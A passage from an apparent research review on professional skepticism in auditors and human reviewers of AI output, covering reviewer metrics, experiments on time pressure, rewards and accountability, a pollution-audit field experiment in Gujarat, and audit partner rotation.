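Regulators judge skepticism mainly by reading the audit file afterwards. Robinson and Quadackers both cite an analysis of fraud-related SEC enforcement cases, which found a lack of professional skepticism in 60% of them. The investigators already knew that those audits had failed. An odd sale in December looks like an obvious warning to someone who knows that revenue was false, and the auditor who accepted an explanation for it looks careless, but the same sale at an honest company might have seemed unremarkable.

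The analysis also covered only failed audits. If 60% of successful audits had the same gaps in their files, the gaps would not explain the failures. Ciolek (2017), in *Professional Skepticism in Auditing and Its Characteristics*, notes that it is often hard to tell whether a lack of skepticism was the main cause of a deficiency. The auditor may have been suspicious but short of time, or may not have known enough to see the problem.

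Routine inspections are less prone to hindsight bias because the inspectors may not know whether the accounts are wrong. But they still have to infer how skeptical the auditor was from what is missing in her file. A fairer test would give inspectors a mix of failed and successful audits without telling them which were which.

### What a manager of AI reviewers can record

A manager whose staff review AI output can measure some things more easily than an accounting researcher can. Her software can log every decision, and she can plant errors in the output to see whether reviewers catch them.

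| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | A sudden change in decisions | Whether the reviewer changed or the AI's work did |
| Review time | Approvals too quick for anyone to have read the item | What the reviewer did while the item was open |
| Questions asked | Doubts about a particular item | Doubts she settled herself or kept to herself |
| Confidence | How sure she felt | Whether she had good reason to feel sure |
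| Catch rate on seeded errors | The share of known defects she stops | Sound items she rejects, and defects unlike the seeded ones |

Review time is easy to collect but hard to interpret. Nolder and Kadous call it a very rough measure of how deeply someone thinks. If a developer approves a 400-line change in two seconds, she did not read it. If she takes ten minutes, she may have read every line or been interrupted, and an expert might have found the fault in one minute. A manager could learn more from what the developer opened and ran. It is a good sign if she went straight to the payment code or tried an input that might break it, and a worse one if she read only the agent's summary and the list of passing tests.

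The number of questions a reviewer asks is a poor measure of their quality, since a question about a variable's name counts as much as one about a deleted folder. It also helps to record what happened after each question. If a reviewer asks why an agent needs to delete a folder, then approves the deletion before she gets an answer, she was skeptical but didn't act on it, and her manager should ask why she didn't wait.

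A manager can check a reviewer's stated confidence against the defects later found in the items she approved. If she says she is 95% sure of each item, about one in twenty should turn out to be defective. This check works only if someone eventually finds the defects. In experiments on AI review, people's confidence did not track how well they detected errors.

Of the five measures, only the catch rate, the share of seeded errors a reviewer finds, measures detection directly. The manager should seed several kinds of error, because a reviewer who spots an invented legal citation may overlook a wrong total. She also needs items known to be sound for comparison, and enough seeded errors that luck does not decide the result. Reviewers who know what their manager counts may leave items open for longer or ask easy questions to improve their figures. The catch rate is harder to inflate, provided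 that the seeded errors look like real ones.

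## Experiments on auditors: time pressure, trust and experience

Seeded errors can show a manager that a reviewer's scrutiny has dropped, but not why. Experiments give better evidence of the cause, and accounting researchers have run them on auditors and accounting students since at least the 1980s. Most results suggest that a good history with a client and a reassuring message about risk both make people less skeptical, but the results on time pressure conflict.

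### Budgets and deadlines

An auditor can be short of time because of a budget, which limits the hours she may charge to a job, or a deadline, which fixes when she must finish. If she overruns her budget, she can work extra evenings and leave them off her timesheet. This is bad practice, but Robinson notes that it may not harm the audit directly. Close to a deadline she has no spare evenings, so she has to do less work or do it faster.

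Auditors seem to find deadlines harder than time budgets. In *Survey On The Differential Effects Of Time Deadline Pressure*, Kelly, Margheim and Pattison found that senior auditors had faced deadline pressure more often than budget pressure over the previous year, and most said it caused them more stress. Junior staff had faced both about equally often. In a related study that used written cases, *An Empirical Analysis Of The Effects Of Auditor Time Budget Pressure*, Margheim, Kelley and Pattison found that either kind of pressure raised stress a good deal by itself, and that adding the other raised it little further.

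Otley and Pierce (1996), in *Auditor time budget pressure*, surveyed practicing auditors and found that they cut corners much more as their time budgets came to seem unattainable. Auditors may not admit everything in a survey, and firms that set impossible budgets may have other problems that encourage bad work. Experiments avoid the second difficulty by assigning budgets at random.

### What people skip when time is short

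McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, had auditors test a company's inventory under four levels of time pressure. According to Robinson's summary, they worked more efficiently but less effectively as the pressure rose. Mocadlo (2016), in *How Do Auditors Order Their Tasks*, describes McDaniel's results from 1988. Auditors with a structured list of tests dropped some tests entirely and finished the others, while those with looser instructions who ran out of time were more likely to do only part of every test.

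Robinson's own experiment gave 65 accounting students 15 minutes to judge whether a company had allowed enough for customers who would never pay their bills. One group read that the time was "extremely limited" and that only 45% of students had finished such a case before, and worked in front of a projected countdown. The second group, in another room, read that the same 15 minutes were "extremely reasonable" and that 95% had finished.

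Each student also received ten tickets for a cash draw and three sealed envelopes of extra evidence. Students had to give up tickets to open an envelope, and only those who reached the right answer could enter their remaining tickets in the draw. Being thorough therefore meant giving up tickets, much as it takes extra hours in a real audit. Robinson also planted three contradictions in the case. For example, the chief executive said that four of the ten largest customers showed signs of bankruptcy, while the controller said that two did.

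Students under greater pressure opened fewer envelopes and identified fewer contradictions, with correlations of −0.27 and −0.28. Pressure accounted for a modest 7% to 8% of the variation in each behavior, but trait questionnaires accounted for only about 1% in the studies that Khan and Oczkowski pooled. Greater pressure was also correlated with lower state skepticism, but more weakly (−0.23), and with so few students the correlation fell just short of statistical significance on the usual two-sided test.

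The two groups differed less than you would expect from their instructions. Before they started, the pressured students expected to have less time, but the groups' total scores were nearly the same on six questions about time, most of which were asked after the case. Fifteen minutes was tight for everyone. Robinson therefore compared heavy pressure with slightly lighter pressure, and the results may understate the difference between a rushed reviewer and one with no time limit.

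Holstrom (2015), in *The Effect of Time Pressure on Professional Skepticism Levels*, also tested student auditors, with inconclusive results for state skepticism. Time pressure did lower their scores for trait skepticism, which is odd because traits are supposed to be lasting. Perhaps students who have just rushed through a case are less willing to describe themselves as people who take their time over decisions.

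Robinson also tested a possible remedy. Half the students read a manager's account of the benefits of skepticism, and the other half read about the harm that follows when auditors lack it. Research on health advice had suggested that warnings of loss would be more persuasive, but the choice of message had almost no correlation with the students' state skepticism (−0.08). The students correctly recalled the tone of what they had read, but the groups barely differed when asked whether they thought more about the benefits of skepticism or the consequences of lacking it. The message was only a reminder in the case file, and a more forceful one might have worked better.

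### Why pressure sometimes seems to help

A Brazilian experiment suggests the opposite. In *Effect of Time Pressure and Professional Skepticism About the Judgment and Decision-Making* (2025), 47 early-career auditors worked on a case with a misstated balance. The researchers varied the time pressure and tried to put some auditors in a skeptical frame of mind. Auditors under pressure were more likely to perform all the audit procedures. Those in a skeptical frame of mind were more likely to recommend correcting the balance, as were those who were both skeptical and under pressure.

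This experiment had only 47 participants, so chance could have strongly influenced the results. *Influence of Trust, Time Pressure and Complexity Factors in Judgment and Decision-Making* reports a larger experiment with 126 independent auditors, in which time pressure made them less inclined to make a proposed correction to the accounts. But there are also reasons to think the smaller experiment found something real.

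Mild time pressure can improve concentration. Robinson describes a 1995 experiment by Choo in which auditors' judgments improved as pressure rose from low to moderate, then worsened as it rose from moderate to high. People who are slightly short of time may at first ignore only irrelevant details, which improves their judgment, and start to miss relevant ones when the pressure increases further. Glover's 1997 work fits the first half of this account. He found that time pressure reduced, but did not eliminate, the extent to which irrelevant information tends to weaken auditors' judgments.

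This explanation can fit almost any result, because pressure can be called moderate whenever it helps and high whenever it harms. An experiment with two levels of pressure can't reveal a curve, and Robinson's summary of McDaniel's four levels mentions no middle range in which pressure improved the auditors' effectiveness.

Mocadlo tested a different possibility, that auditors save time by completing every step but doing some less thoroughly. He distinguishes between satisfying the letter of an instruction and satisfying its spirit. The two are the same for a task like checking that two totals agree, which an auditor has either done or not, but they can differ widely when she tests a company's estimate. She is supposed to consider changes in the economy, the industry and the company, but she could base her expectation on last year's estimate alone, and her file would still contain a completed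 test.

In Mocadlo's experiment, experienced auditors from three firms had to check that a company had recorded its sales correctly and test an estimate. They chose which to do first, and some had less time than the two tasks normally take. Most started with the sales check, and for them a shorter time limit reduced the quality of their work on the estimate but not on the sales. For auditors who started with the estimate, it reduced quality somewhat on both tasks.

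Other experiments that Mocadlo reviews found a similar pattern. In Braun's 2000 experiment, time pressure left auditors' performance unchanged on the main, clear-cut part of a task but reduced it on a secondary part that required more judgment. Bowrin and King (2010), in *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, studied 63 public accountants and found that a shorter time limit left performance unchanged on a simple task but lowered it on a complex one.

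Auditors under pressure may complete every procedure, because a gap in the list would be obvious, but give each one less thought. That would make the Brazilian result less surprising. A count of completed procedures would then make their work look better than it was. Robinson's students, by contrast, could leave an envelope sealed without skipping a required step. McDaniel's 1988 results fit this explanation less well, because auditors with a structured list left out whole tests, although they may have run out of time.

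Auditors may also save time selectively, where an error seems unlikely. Coram, Ng and Woodliff tested this in *The Effect of Risk Misstatement* (2004) by varying both budget pressure and the risk that the accounts were wrong. They measured how inclined auditors were to accept doubtful evidence and to stop testing a sample early. When the risk was high, auditors under budget pressure were less inclined to take one of these shortcuts, but not the other. Cutting corners selectively could be good calibration if the auditor has judged the risk correctly. But when Mocadlo told auditors that the account behind the estimate was high-risk, they tested it no earlier and no better.

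People under pressure may still report a problem they have already noticed. In *Staff auditor reporting decisions under time deadline pressure*, 67 accounting students decided whether to report an issue that might not be large enough to matter. Most reported it regardless of the deadline and of what their senior seemed to want. The researchers attribute this partly to a wish to avoid responsibility for a subjective decision. Reporting an issue takes little time and passes the decision to a superior, but looking for issues takes time that a hurried auditor doesn't have.

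Advance warning of time pressure also seems to help. Mocadlo cites a 2011 experiment by Low and Tan in which auditors who knew that time would be short tended to perform better, especially when they were instructed to develop alternative procedures. An auditor who knows beforehand can decide which tests to redesign, instead of learning of the shortage halfway through and having to work faster or stay later.

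Accounting experiments offer less evidence about tiredness than about tight deadlines. *Temporada Agitada de Auditoria e Ego Depletion no Ceticismo Profissional*, by Miranda, Schlotefeldt and colleagues, found that mental depletion reduced skepticism among 57 business students. The experiment relies on the theory that exercising self-control uses up a limited mental resource, an effect psychologists have had difficulty reproducing in large studies. The result is weak evidence about auditors in the tenth week of a busy season, and weaker still about people who approve requests all year.

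### Being told that the risk is low

Auditors assess the risk of fraud when they plan an audit, before they have examined most of the evidence. Payne and Ramsay (2005), in *Fraud risk assessments and auditors' professional skepticism*, tested whether this assessment affects how skeptical auditors are later. They gave some practicing auditors a low assessment of fraud risk, others a moderate or high one, and a control group none. The group given the low assessment was the least skeptical, followed by the control group and then the group given the higher assessment.

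The warning of higher risk had no detectable effect on senior auditors' skepticism compared with the control group. A firm that relies on risk ratings to keep its auditors alert might therefore find that low ratings reduce alertness more reliably than high ratings increase it.

Payne and Ramsay measured skepticism by how truthful the auditors thought the client was. By that measure, some decline in skepticism after a low fraud-risk rating is good calibration. It becomes a problem if an auditor also examines the evidence less carefully, because she is then less likely to discover that the rating was wrong. In two experiments with a total of 258 auditors, Rose and Rose (2003), in *The effects of fraud risk assessments and a risk analysis decision aid*, found that those who faced a low assessed risk of fraud evaluated the evidence less thoroughly than those who faced a high one. If the audit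 team then finds nothing and rates the risk as low again the next year, the second rating will look better supported than the first, although it may rest on less careful work.

### A good history with the client

An auditor who has worked with a client before also has her own impression of its managers. Popova (2013), in *Exploration of skepticism, client‐specific experiences, and audit judgments*, gave auditing students a good history with an imaginary client, a bad one or none. This history had the most influence on their initial expectations. Personality mattered at this stage mainly for students with no history. When they evaluated the evidence, however, students with higher trait skepticism were more sensitive to signs of fraud.

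Fatmawati, Mustikarini and Fransiska (2018), in *Does Accounting Education Affect Professional Skepticism and Audit Judgment?*, repeated the first part of the test with 227 students in Indonesia. The students read about a misstatement and guessed its cause on a scale from −10 (fraud) to 10 (honest error). The researchers divided them into a more skeptical and a less skeptical group by their scores on Hurtt's trait scale.

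| History with the client | Less skeptical students | More skeptical students |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | −1.25 | −1.17 |
| None | 0.56 | −0.81 |
| Good | 1.79 | −0.14 |

The gap between a good and a bad history with a client was about three points for the less skeptical students and one point for the others. Fatmawati and colleagues conclude that skeptical people keep their judgment regardless of that history. Popova also found that history had more influence on less skeptical students, but the Indonesian data alone do not establish this, because the difference between the two groups' responses was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.42). The overall effect of history was clearer, though modest compared with the large differences between individual students.

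The "history" in this experiment was a short passage of text, and the whole questionnaire took about 20 minutes. Students with the good version read that they had worked with the client for more than five years, knew most of its managers and had never doubted their honesty. These students rated the client's trustworthiness at 5.7 out of 10, compared with 4.7 among students who had read about a bad history. Five real years of prompt answers would probably build much more trust, so the experiment may understate the effect. But a real auditor has also spent those years collecting evidence about her client, so her trust may be justified. The experiment can't test whether it is, because the history was invented.

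The other experiments on auditors also use written cases, in sessions that typically last less than an hour. They can show that a paragraph about honest managers or a countdown on a screen changes what people do next, but not how quickly scrutiny fades over years with one client or over hundreds of decisions, or whether the decline levels off.

Popova, Jenkins and Fay (2015), in *Effects of Client Familiarity and Engagement Risk on Audit Decisions*, asked 64 practicing auditors to plan tests for fraud and told some of them what the audit team had done the previous year. Those who knew stayed close to the old plan, which works poorly against a manager who has also seen it. The others concentrated on areas that auditors generally regard as risky and on their firm's standard procedures, and on high-risk audits they were more likely to want a forensic specialist's advice. An auditor new to a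 risky client may therefore think more deeply about it, but she starts from a standard list rather than knowledge of the company.

*Staffing Continuity and Audit Quality*, a recent paper by Hammersley, Ricci and Rowley, examines how expecting to return to a client affects junior auditors. According to UNLV, where Rowley works, the findings suggest that auditors who expect to return can put in more effort and show more skepticism, but that this depends on the interpersonal demands of the task. Such an auditor has a reason to avoid shortcuts that she would have to deal with next year, but she also has a reason to avoid annoying people she will have to work with again.

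### What experience adds

Mark Nelson, whose model separates skeptical judgment from skeptical action, also pointed out that experience can make auditors less skeptical. An experienced auditor knows which errors are common and where to look for them. But she has also seen many strange figures with innocent causes, so she may accept an innocent explanation for the next one more readily. If she had investigated 100 unexplained jumps in revenue and only one was fraudulent, she would be right to consider fraud unlikely in the next case, but she could easily stop investigating before ruling it out.

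Payne and Ramsay found that junior staff were more skeptical than senior auditors. Their study measured skepticism as doubt about the client's truthfulness, so the seniors may have become complacent, or may have learned that most clients tell the truth. In the Brazilian experiment, by contrast, more experienced auditors were more likely to recommend correcting the misstated balance. These findings are compatible, because an auditor can believe that a client is honest and still recognize that a number is wrong.

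The kind of experience also matters. Rose (2007), in *Attention to Evidence of Aggressive Financial Reporting and Intentional Misstatement Judgments*, studied 125 practicing auditors who saw signs that a company was stretching the accounting rules to improve its results. General audit experience did not predict how much attention they paid to those signs or whether they thought someone had misstated the accounts on purpose. Auditors with more experience of fraud were more likely to suspect a deliberate misstatement when the signs were present.

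Auditors who were less trusting by nature paid more attention to the signs, and so did those Rose had put in a more skeptical frame of mind. Auditors who paid more attention were more likely to suspect deliberate misstatement. A firm could try to make its staff more skeptical, but experience of fraud is harder to supply, because an auditor may work for many years without knowingly encountering a case.

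## Experiments on auditors: rewards, accountability, ways of thinking and who pays

An auditor who suspects a misstatement has to decide whether to pursue it. The extra work may put her over budget and annoy the client, and she will probably find an innocent explanation. Her decision can therefore depend on how she expects her supervisor to treat her if she finds nothing wrong. Researchers have tried to change both that expectation and how auditors think about evidence. The most thorough test took place outside accounting, among pollution auditors in India.

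### The outcome effect

Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, asked 96 audit seniors, who supervise junior staff, to evaluate a fictional junior called Sam. Sam was checking the revenue of a sporting goods division, which had grown by about 7% although the division had lost a fifth of both its employees and its production space. He investigated, went well over budget, and learned that the division had moved some work overseas. Some seniors read that the revenue figure was correct. The others read that the overseas operation had recorded sales too early. Sam had the same reason to investigate in both versions, so his skepticism deserved the same rating.

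The seniors rated Sam on a scale from −5 (below expectations) to +5 (above expectations). When he had kept his senior informed, his average rating was 3.18 if he found a misstatement and 1.69 if he didn't. Schaefer and Brazel report in *Research Insights—Auditor Professional Skepticism Part I* that the gap remained even when the senior had approved the extra work. It also remained when there was strong support from the client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit.

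A supervisor who doesn't know what the evidence looked like might sensibly treat the result as a clue to whether the investigation was a good idea. These seniors did know, so they had little excuse for doing so. Even when Sam found nothing, his rating was above zero, the point at which he met expectations, so he received less praise but no reprimand. Less praise can still hurt an auditor's career, because firms rank staff against colleagues at the same level when they decide on raises and promotions.

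Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment in a paper also called *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*. Their 89 seniors came from two large firms and had more experience of evaluating staff than the original participants, but gave almost the same ratings. They gave Sam 3.26 if he found a misstatement and 1.65 if he didn't, a gap of about one standard deviation.

The researchers also tried to remove the effect by giving half the seniors a note in the budget file that described the inconsistency Sam had noticed, cited the auditing standards that required him to follow it up, and listed his extra tests. The note made no real difference to the average rating for a fruitless search, which was 1.63 without it and 1.67 with it. Seniors who read it were perhaps a little more willing to call the extra hours a normal cost of the audit instead of lost time. About a fifth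 of the seniors misremembered whether they had seen a detailed explanation, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Nobody in this experiment rated an auditor who noticed the inconsistency and ignored it, so the ratings don't show whether Sam would have done better to stay quiet. Suppose one investigation in twenty finds a misstatement. Under the second experiment's ratings, an auditor who investigates all twenty inconsistencies would average about 1.73. A colleague who ignores them and finishes on budget would be rated higher if he got a 2, and he might well get it, because his supervisor will seldom learn what he ignored.

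### Rewarding a search that finds nothing

NC State's *Study Highlights Challenges of Encouraging Skepticism in Financial Statement Auditors* (2021) summarizes three experiments by Joseph Brazel, Justin Leiby and Tammie Schaefer on rewarding auditors for skepticism. They call it "costly skepticism" when a reasonable investigation uses up time or goodwill and finds no misstatement. In the first experiment, 112 auditors with three to five years' experience imagined having just carried out such an investigation for a supervisor they had not worked with before. Half read that they had received a good evaluation for it, and the others read that they had received a middling one. All of them then reviewed a company whose sales had grown even though other figures, such as its number of customers, had fallen.

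The reward backfired, making auditors who had received the good evaluation less likely to act on the warning sign. Their questionnaire answers suggest that the evaluation surprised them and that they decided to quit while they were ahead. An earlier version of the paper, *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, adds that these auditors still recognized that severe warning signs contradicted the client's figures, but were less willing to tell their manager.

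The researchers assigned the evaluations but not the auditors' reactions to them, so quitting while ahead is a likely but unproven explanation. Their second experiment supports it. The 36 practicing auditors responded as before, but the same reward made 52 graduate students more likely to follow up on warning signs and did not surprise them. Brazel infers that auditors learn on the job to expect no reward for an investigation that finds nothing wrong.

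In the third experiment, half of 71 accounting students read that their supervisor consistently supported costly skepticism, and they identified and investigated more warning signs than the other half. This is encouraging for firms with new recruits, but the experiment included no practicing auditors, for whom a single reward had backfired. The only evidence on how consistent support affects practicing auditors comes from the first experiment, where those who said their supervisors had often rewarded costly skepticism were more motivated to be skeptical, although this did not cancel out the harm from the surprise reward.

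Regular rewards for investigations that did find a misstatement had no such benefit. One reason may be that few auditors can count on them, since 26% of those in the experiment said they had never detected a material misstatement (one large enough to matter to investors). These auditors have little reason to investigate if their firm praises only successful searches. The early version of the paper also criticizes firms for teaching skepticism with cases that usually contain a misstatement. Trainees could practice on cases where a warning sign turns out to be harmless, and supervisors could practice giving credit for investigating it.

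Supervisors may need support of their own before they give that credit. In a survey of 127 audit supervisors by the same researchers, supervisors evaluated a subordinate's costly skepticism more favorably if they expected their own superiors to reward them for it. Those who had worked in teams where people consulted one another also evaluated it more favorably. The survey can't show that either factor caused the more favorable evaluations, but its results are consistent with the third experiment.

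Promising a reward in advance may work better than giving one unexpectedly. *Eliciting deliberative and implemental mindsets in audit planning* describes an experiment in which auditors planned how to look for fraud. Some knew they would be paid for an effective plan, some expected to account for their work, and the rest worked anonymously. Those who expected payment were better at identifying potential fraud, chose more effective procedures and planned more hours for them. Unlike Brazel's auditors, they knew beforehand what would earn the reward, and a plan can be good whether or not the company has committed fraud.

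### Having to justify a judgment

Audit firms already hold their staff accountable for their work, but they can ask auditors to justify either their conclusions or how they reached them. *The comparative effect of process and outcome accountability in enhancing professional scepticism* (Kim, Trotman and Fargher, 2015) compared the two approaches among novice auditors and audit seniors. On four measures, auditors showed more skepticism when they expected to justify their process than when they expected to justify their final judgment. The increase was larger for novices than for seniors.

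A plausible reason is that an auditor who has to defend only her conclusion can pick one her supervisor already favors. If she has to explain how she reached it, she needs to have looked at the evidence against it. Sam's note in the budget file also explained a process and changed nothing, but it reached the supervisor after the work was over. Kim and colleagues changed what auditors expected while the auditors were still deciding. Process accountability might therefore improve an auditor's work without making her supervisor judge the result more fairly.

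Requiring too much explanation may make reviewers less skeptical. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey by Westermann and colleagues in which auditors said that inspections and reviews of their files made them more skeptical, while tight budgets and excessive documentation made them less so. These are auditors' opinions about their own behavior, but they are still a good reason to ask reviewers to justify only the few judgments that matter most.

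Auditors' skepticism may also depend on who will see their work. In *Who's Watching? (2019)*, 47 senior auditors and partners judged whether a company was likely to survive. One group expected an internal review, one was working on a joint audit, in which two firms share responsibility, and one expected no review. The joint-audit group was the least skeptical, although the groups did not differ in how they went about the judgment. With about 16 people in each group, this is weak evidence against joint audits, but it suggests that a second checker does not always make the first more careful.

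A lighter form of accountability is a short message at the start of the task. *Enhancing auditors’ professional skepticism through nudges* tested two of these on 100 young auditors in France. One message praised people their age for noticing signs of aggressive reporting, which means stretching the accounting rules to make a company look better. The other warned that regulators had punished auditors for missing such signs, and asked participants to imagine having to answer for their opinion. Both messages led auditors to rate the client's reporting as more aggressive.

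The case material came from two well-known examples of aggressive reporting, so more suspicion was always the right answer. Including an honest company would have shown whether the messages also caused false alarms. Both messages also mentioned aggressive reporting, which hinted at what to look for. A follow-up experiment that tracked auditors' eye movements offers better support, because those who had read a message looked at the relevant evidence sooner and returned to it more often. They seem to have done more than raise their ratings.

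### Prompts to think differently

Audits are often weak on complex estimates, such as the future value of a business that a company has bought. Auditors can't confirm such a figure with an invoice, and the evidence against it may be scattered across the file. For example, a forecast might assume rising sales while a colleague working on another part of the audit has noted that the company is about to lose its largest customer.

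Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015), in *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, put some auditors into a deliberative mindset, so that they would weigh both sides. These auditors were better at identifying unreasonable estimates, and they noticed and used more of the contradictory information from different parts of the audit. Further analyses suggested that they were thinking differently, not just working harder. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a gain in sensitivity than a lower criterion, because the auditors found better reasons to object.

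Rasso (2015), in *Construal instructions and professional skepticism in evaluating complex estimates*, varied the instructions auditors received for writing up evidence. One group had to interpret the evidence broadly, considering what it all meant together. Another had to interpret each item in detail, which is closer to current practice, and a third received no instructions. Auditors with the broad instructions thought and acted more skeptically than the other two groups, and they processed the evidence better. Many firms respond to criticism by asking for more detailed files, but this result suggests that the detail can hinder skepticism. Rasso also found preliminary signs that a task's complexity can reduce skepticism, even though auditors need it most when evaluating complex estimates.

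Open-minded deliberation may help less when it is time to act. *An investigation of the relationship between mindsets and tasks* found that a deliberative mindset helped auditors make skeptical judgments, while an implemental mindset, which focuses on getting the task done, helped them take skeptical action. An auditor who keeps weighing both sides may never ask for the shipping records. Rasso's instructions improved both thought and action, so the conflict isn't inevitable. A firm could also have auditors first consider what might be wrong with an estimate, then decide exactly which test to run and when.

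The partner who leads an audit can try to influence the team's thinking directly. Harding and Trotman (2017), in *The effect of partner communications of fraud likelihood and skeptical orientation*, distinguish an outward orientation, in which auditors doubt the client, from an inward one, in which they doubt their own judgment. An auditor who has already accepted an explanation may need the inward kind to reconsider it. The effect of low risk ratings in Payne and Ramsay's experiment suggests that a partner who tells the team fraud is unlikely may do more harm than one who says nothing.

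### Rank and learning culture

*Do Higher-Ranking Auditors Behave More Skeptically?*, by Grohnert, Meuwissen and colleagues, tested whether skepticism grows with experience by comparing how 166 auditors of every rank, from associate to partner, searched for evidence. The auditors examined a case about money that customers owed a company, while a computer recorded which documents they opened. Associates, the most junior group, searched the most widely and made the most accurate judgments. Managers and partners searched in a less targeted way.

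The auditors also answered a questionnaire about their firm's learning culture, including whether people could admit mistakes and challenge a judgment. Managers and partners who described a supportive culture searched more skeptically and were more inclined to act on what they found. Those who described an unsupportive culture paid more attention to the client's own documents and less to financial information.

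The researchers could not assign anyone a rank or a culture, so these are associations and may have other causes. Partners might do poorly on this case because they have delegated such work for years. A curious manager may also ask more questions, get more answers and so describe her firm as a good place to learn. Her curiosity would then explain both her search and her view of the culture. Even if culture helps, the pattern among senior staff suggests it takes years to have an effect.

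### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Like the experiments on time pressure and trust, these accounting experiments each lasted a single sitting, so they can't show whether a remedy still helps after many uses. The outcome effect and the backfiring reward have appeared more than once, but only in work by Brazel and his collaborators. The findings on consistent support, process accountability and broad documentation instructions each come from one experiment.

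*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on real audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. Existing safeguards included a limit of three years in a row with the same audit firm, but each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Some auditors charged as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

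The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, compared with the average of 24,000 that other plants reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
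- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced measurements at plants under the ordinary system, so the researchers could compare how honest the auditors were in the two groups. The first two rows below cover soot and dust from boiler chimneys (particulate matter). "Just below the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.

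| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some misreporting continued. Auditors still recorded far more particulate readings just below the limit than the engineers did. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the reformed plants than at the ordinary ones, so better auditors joining the reformed system cannot explain the improvement.

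Plants with reformed audits responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution averaged 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This makes sense because the regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where a plant was less than 50% over. The 0.21 estimate depends on a few very high readings at plants with ordinary audits, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings were real, because those plants had a history of violations.

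The four changes were tested together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The pollution levels that auditors reported rose sharply just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not assign it separately. Some of the changes would probably fail alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

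The reform lasted beyond the experiment. The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and repeat checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), an organization that funds evaluations of development programs. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator now uses software to assign auditors, so that neither the auditors nor its officials can choose the assignments. The gains may not last, however. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeat the measurements could eventually start colluding with the auditors.

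This experiment corrected auditors' incentives more than their attention. Tired or careless auditors would misread pollution in both directions, but most of these errors favored the plant that was paying. Audit firms that reported violations at one plant while hiding them at another evidently knew how to measure pollution. The results are therefore strong evidence that a checker should not depend on the people she checks, and that repeating some of her work can keep her honest. They are much weaker evidence about a developer who has a strong incentive to catch a bad command but approves it because she has already reviewed hundreds that day.

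## Records of real audits and inspections: long relationships, rotation and workload

The experiment in Gujarat lasted two years, but many auditors and inspectors check the same companies for much longer. Records of their work cover these longer periods, but nobody assigned the conditions at random, so researchers have to rule out other explanations for any pattern they find. The evidence that scrutiny fades is stronger for inspectors who return to the same site and for examiners who are short of time than for auditors who keep a client for up to five years.

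### Inferring scrutiny from records

An audit adjustment is a correction to a company's draft accounts that the auditor requires before publication. An adjustment is a fairly direct sign that the auditor found something, but the number of adjustments also depends on how many errors the draft contained. If the company hires better bookkeepers, an equally careful auditor will require fewer adjustments.

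A restatement corrects accounts that a company has already published, so it reveals an error that the auditor missed. Finding the error can take years. If a company announces a restatement soon after a new auditor arrives, she may deserve credit for finding her predecessor's mistake. Researchers therefore distinguish the year the accounts were wrong from the year the company admitted the error.

Many studies of auditing use accruals instead. These are revenues and costs that a company records at a different time from the cash payment, and unusually large ones can mean that managers manipulated profits and the auditor allowed it. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, call accruals an indirect measure because they also reflect the company's business and its own reporting choices.

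Researchers usually measure inspectors' work by counting the violations they cite. If an inspector cites five violations at a restaurant in March and three in September, the kitchen may be cleaner or she may have looked less carefully. Later product recalls avoid this problem because they depend on what happened to the product, not on what the inspector wrote. George Ball, who studied inspections of medical device plants, says in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that recalls are hard to manipulate. But many defects come from causes that no inspector could have seen, so a rise in recalls does not by itself show that inspectors became careless.

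### Rotating audit partners in China and the United States

Many countries require an audit's lead partner to hand over the client after a fixed period, often five years, because she might grow too trusting of its managers or too friendly to challenge them. Her successor should see the company from a new perspective, but also has to learn how it works.

Since 2006, audit firms in China have had to report each public company's pre-audit earnings to the Ministry of Finance. Comparing these with the audited earnings shows whether the auditor required an adjustment. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used these data for 6,341 company-years from 2006 to 2010. They found that adjustments were significantly more frequent in the departing partner's last year before a mandatory rotation and in the new partner's first year.

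A new partner's fresh view of the client could explain the second increase but not the first, since the departing partner has known the client for years. CUHK Business School's *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* attributes the first to a form of peer review. The departing partner knows that a colleague will soon review her work and may tell others in the firm about any problems, so she cleans up the accounts before she leaves. She may also find it easier to demand a correction when she no longer has to get on with the client's managers.

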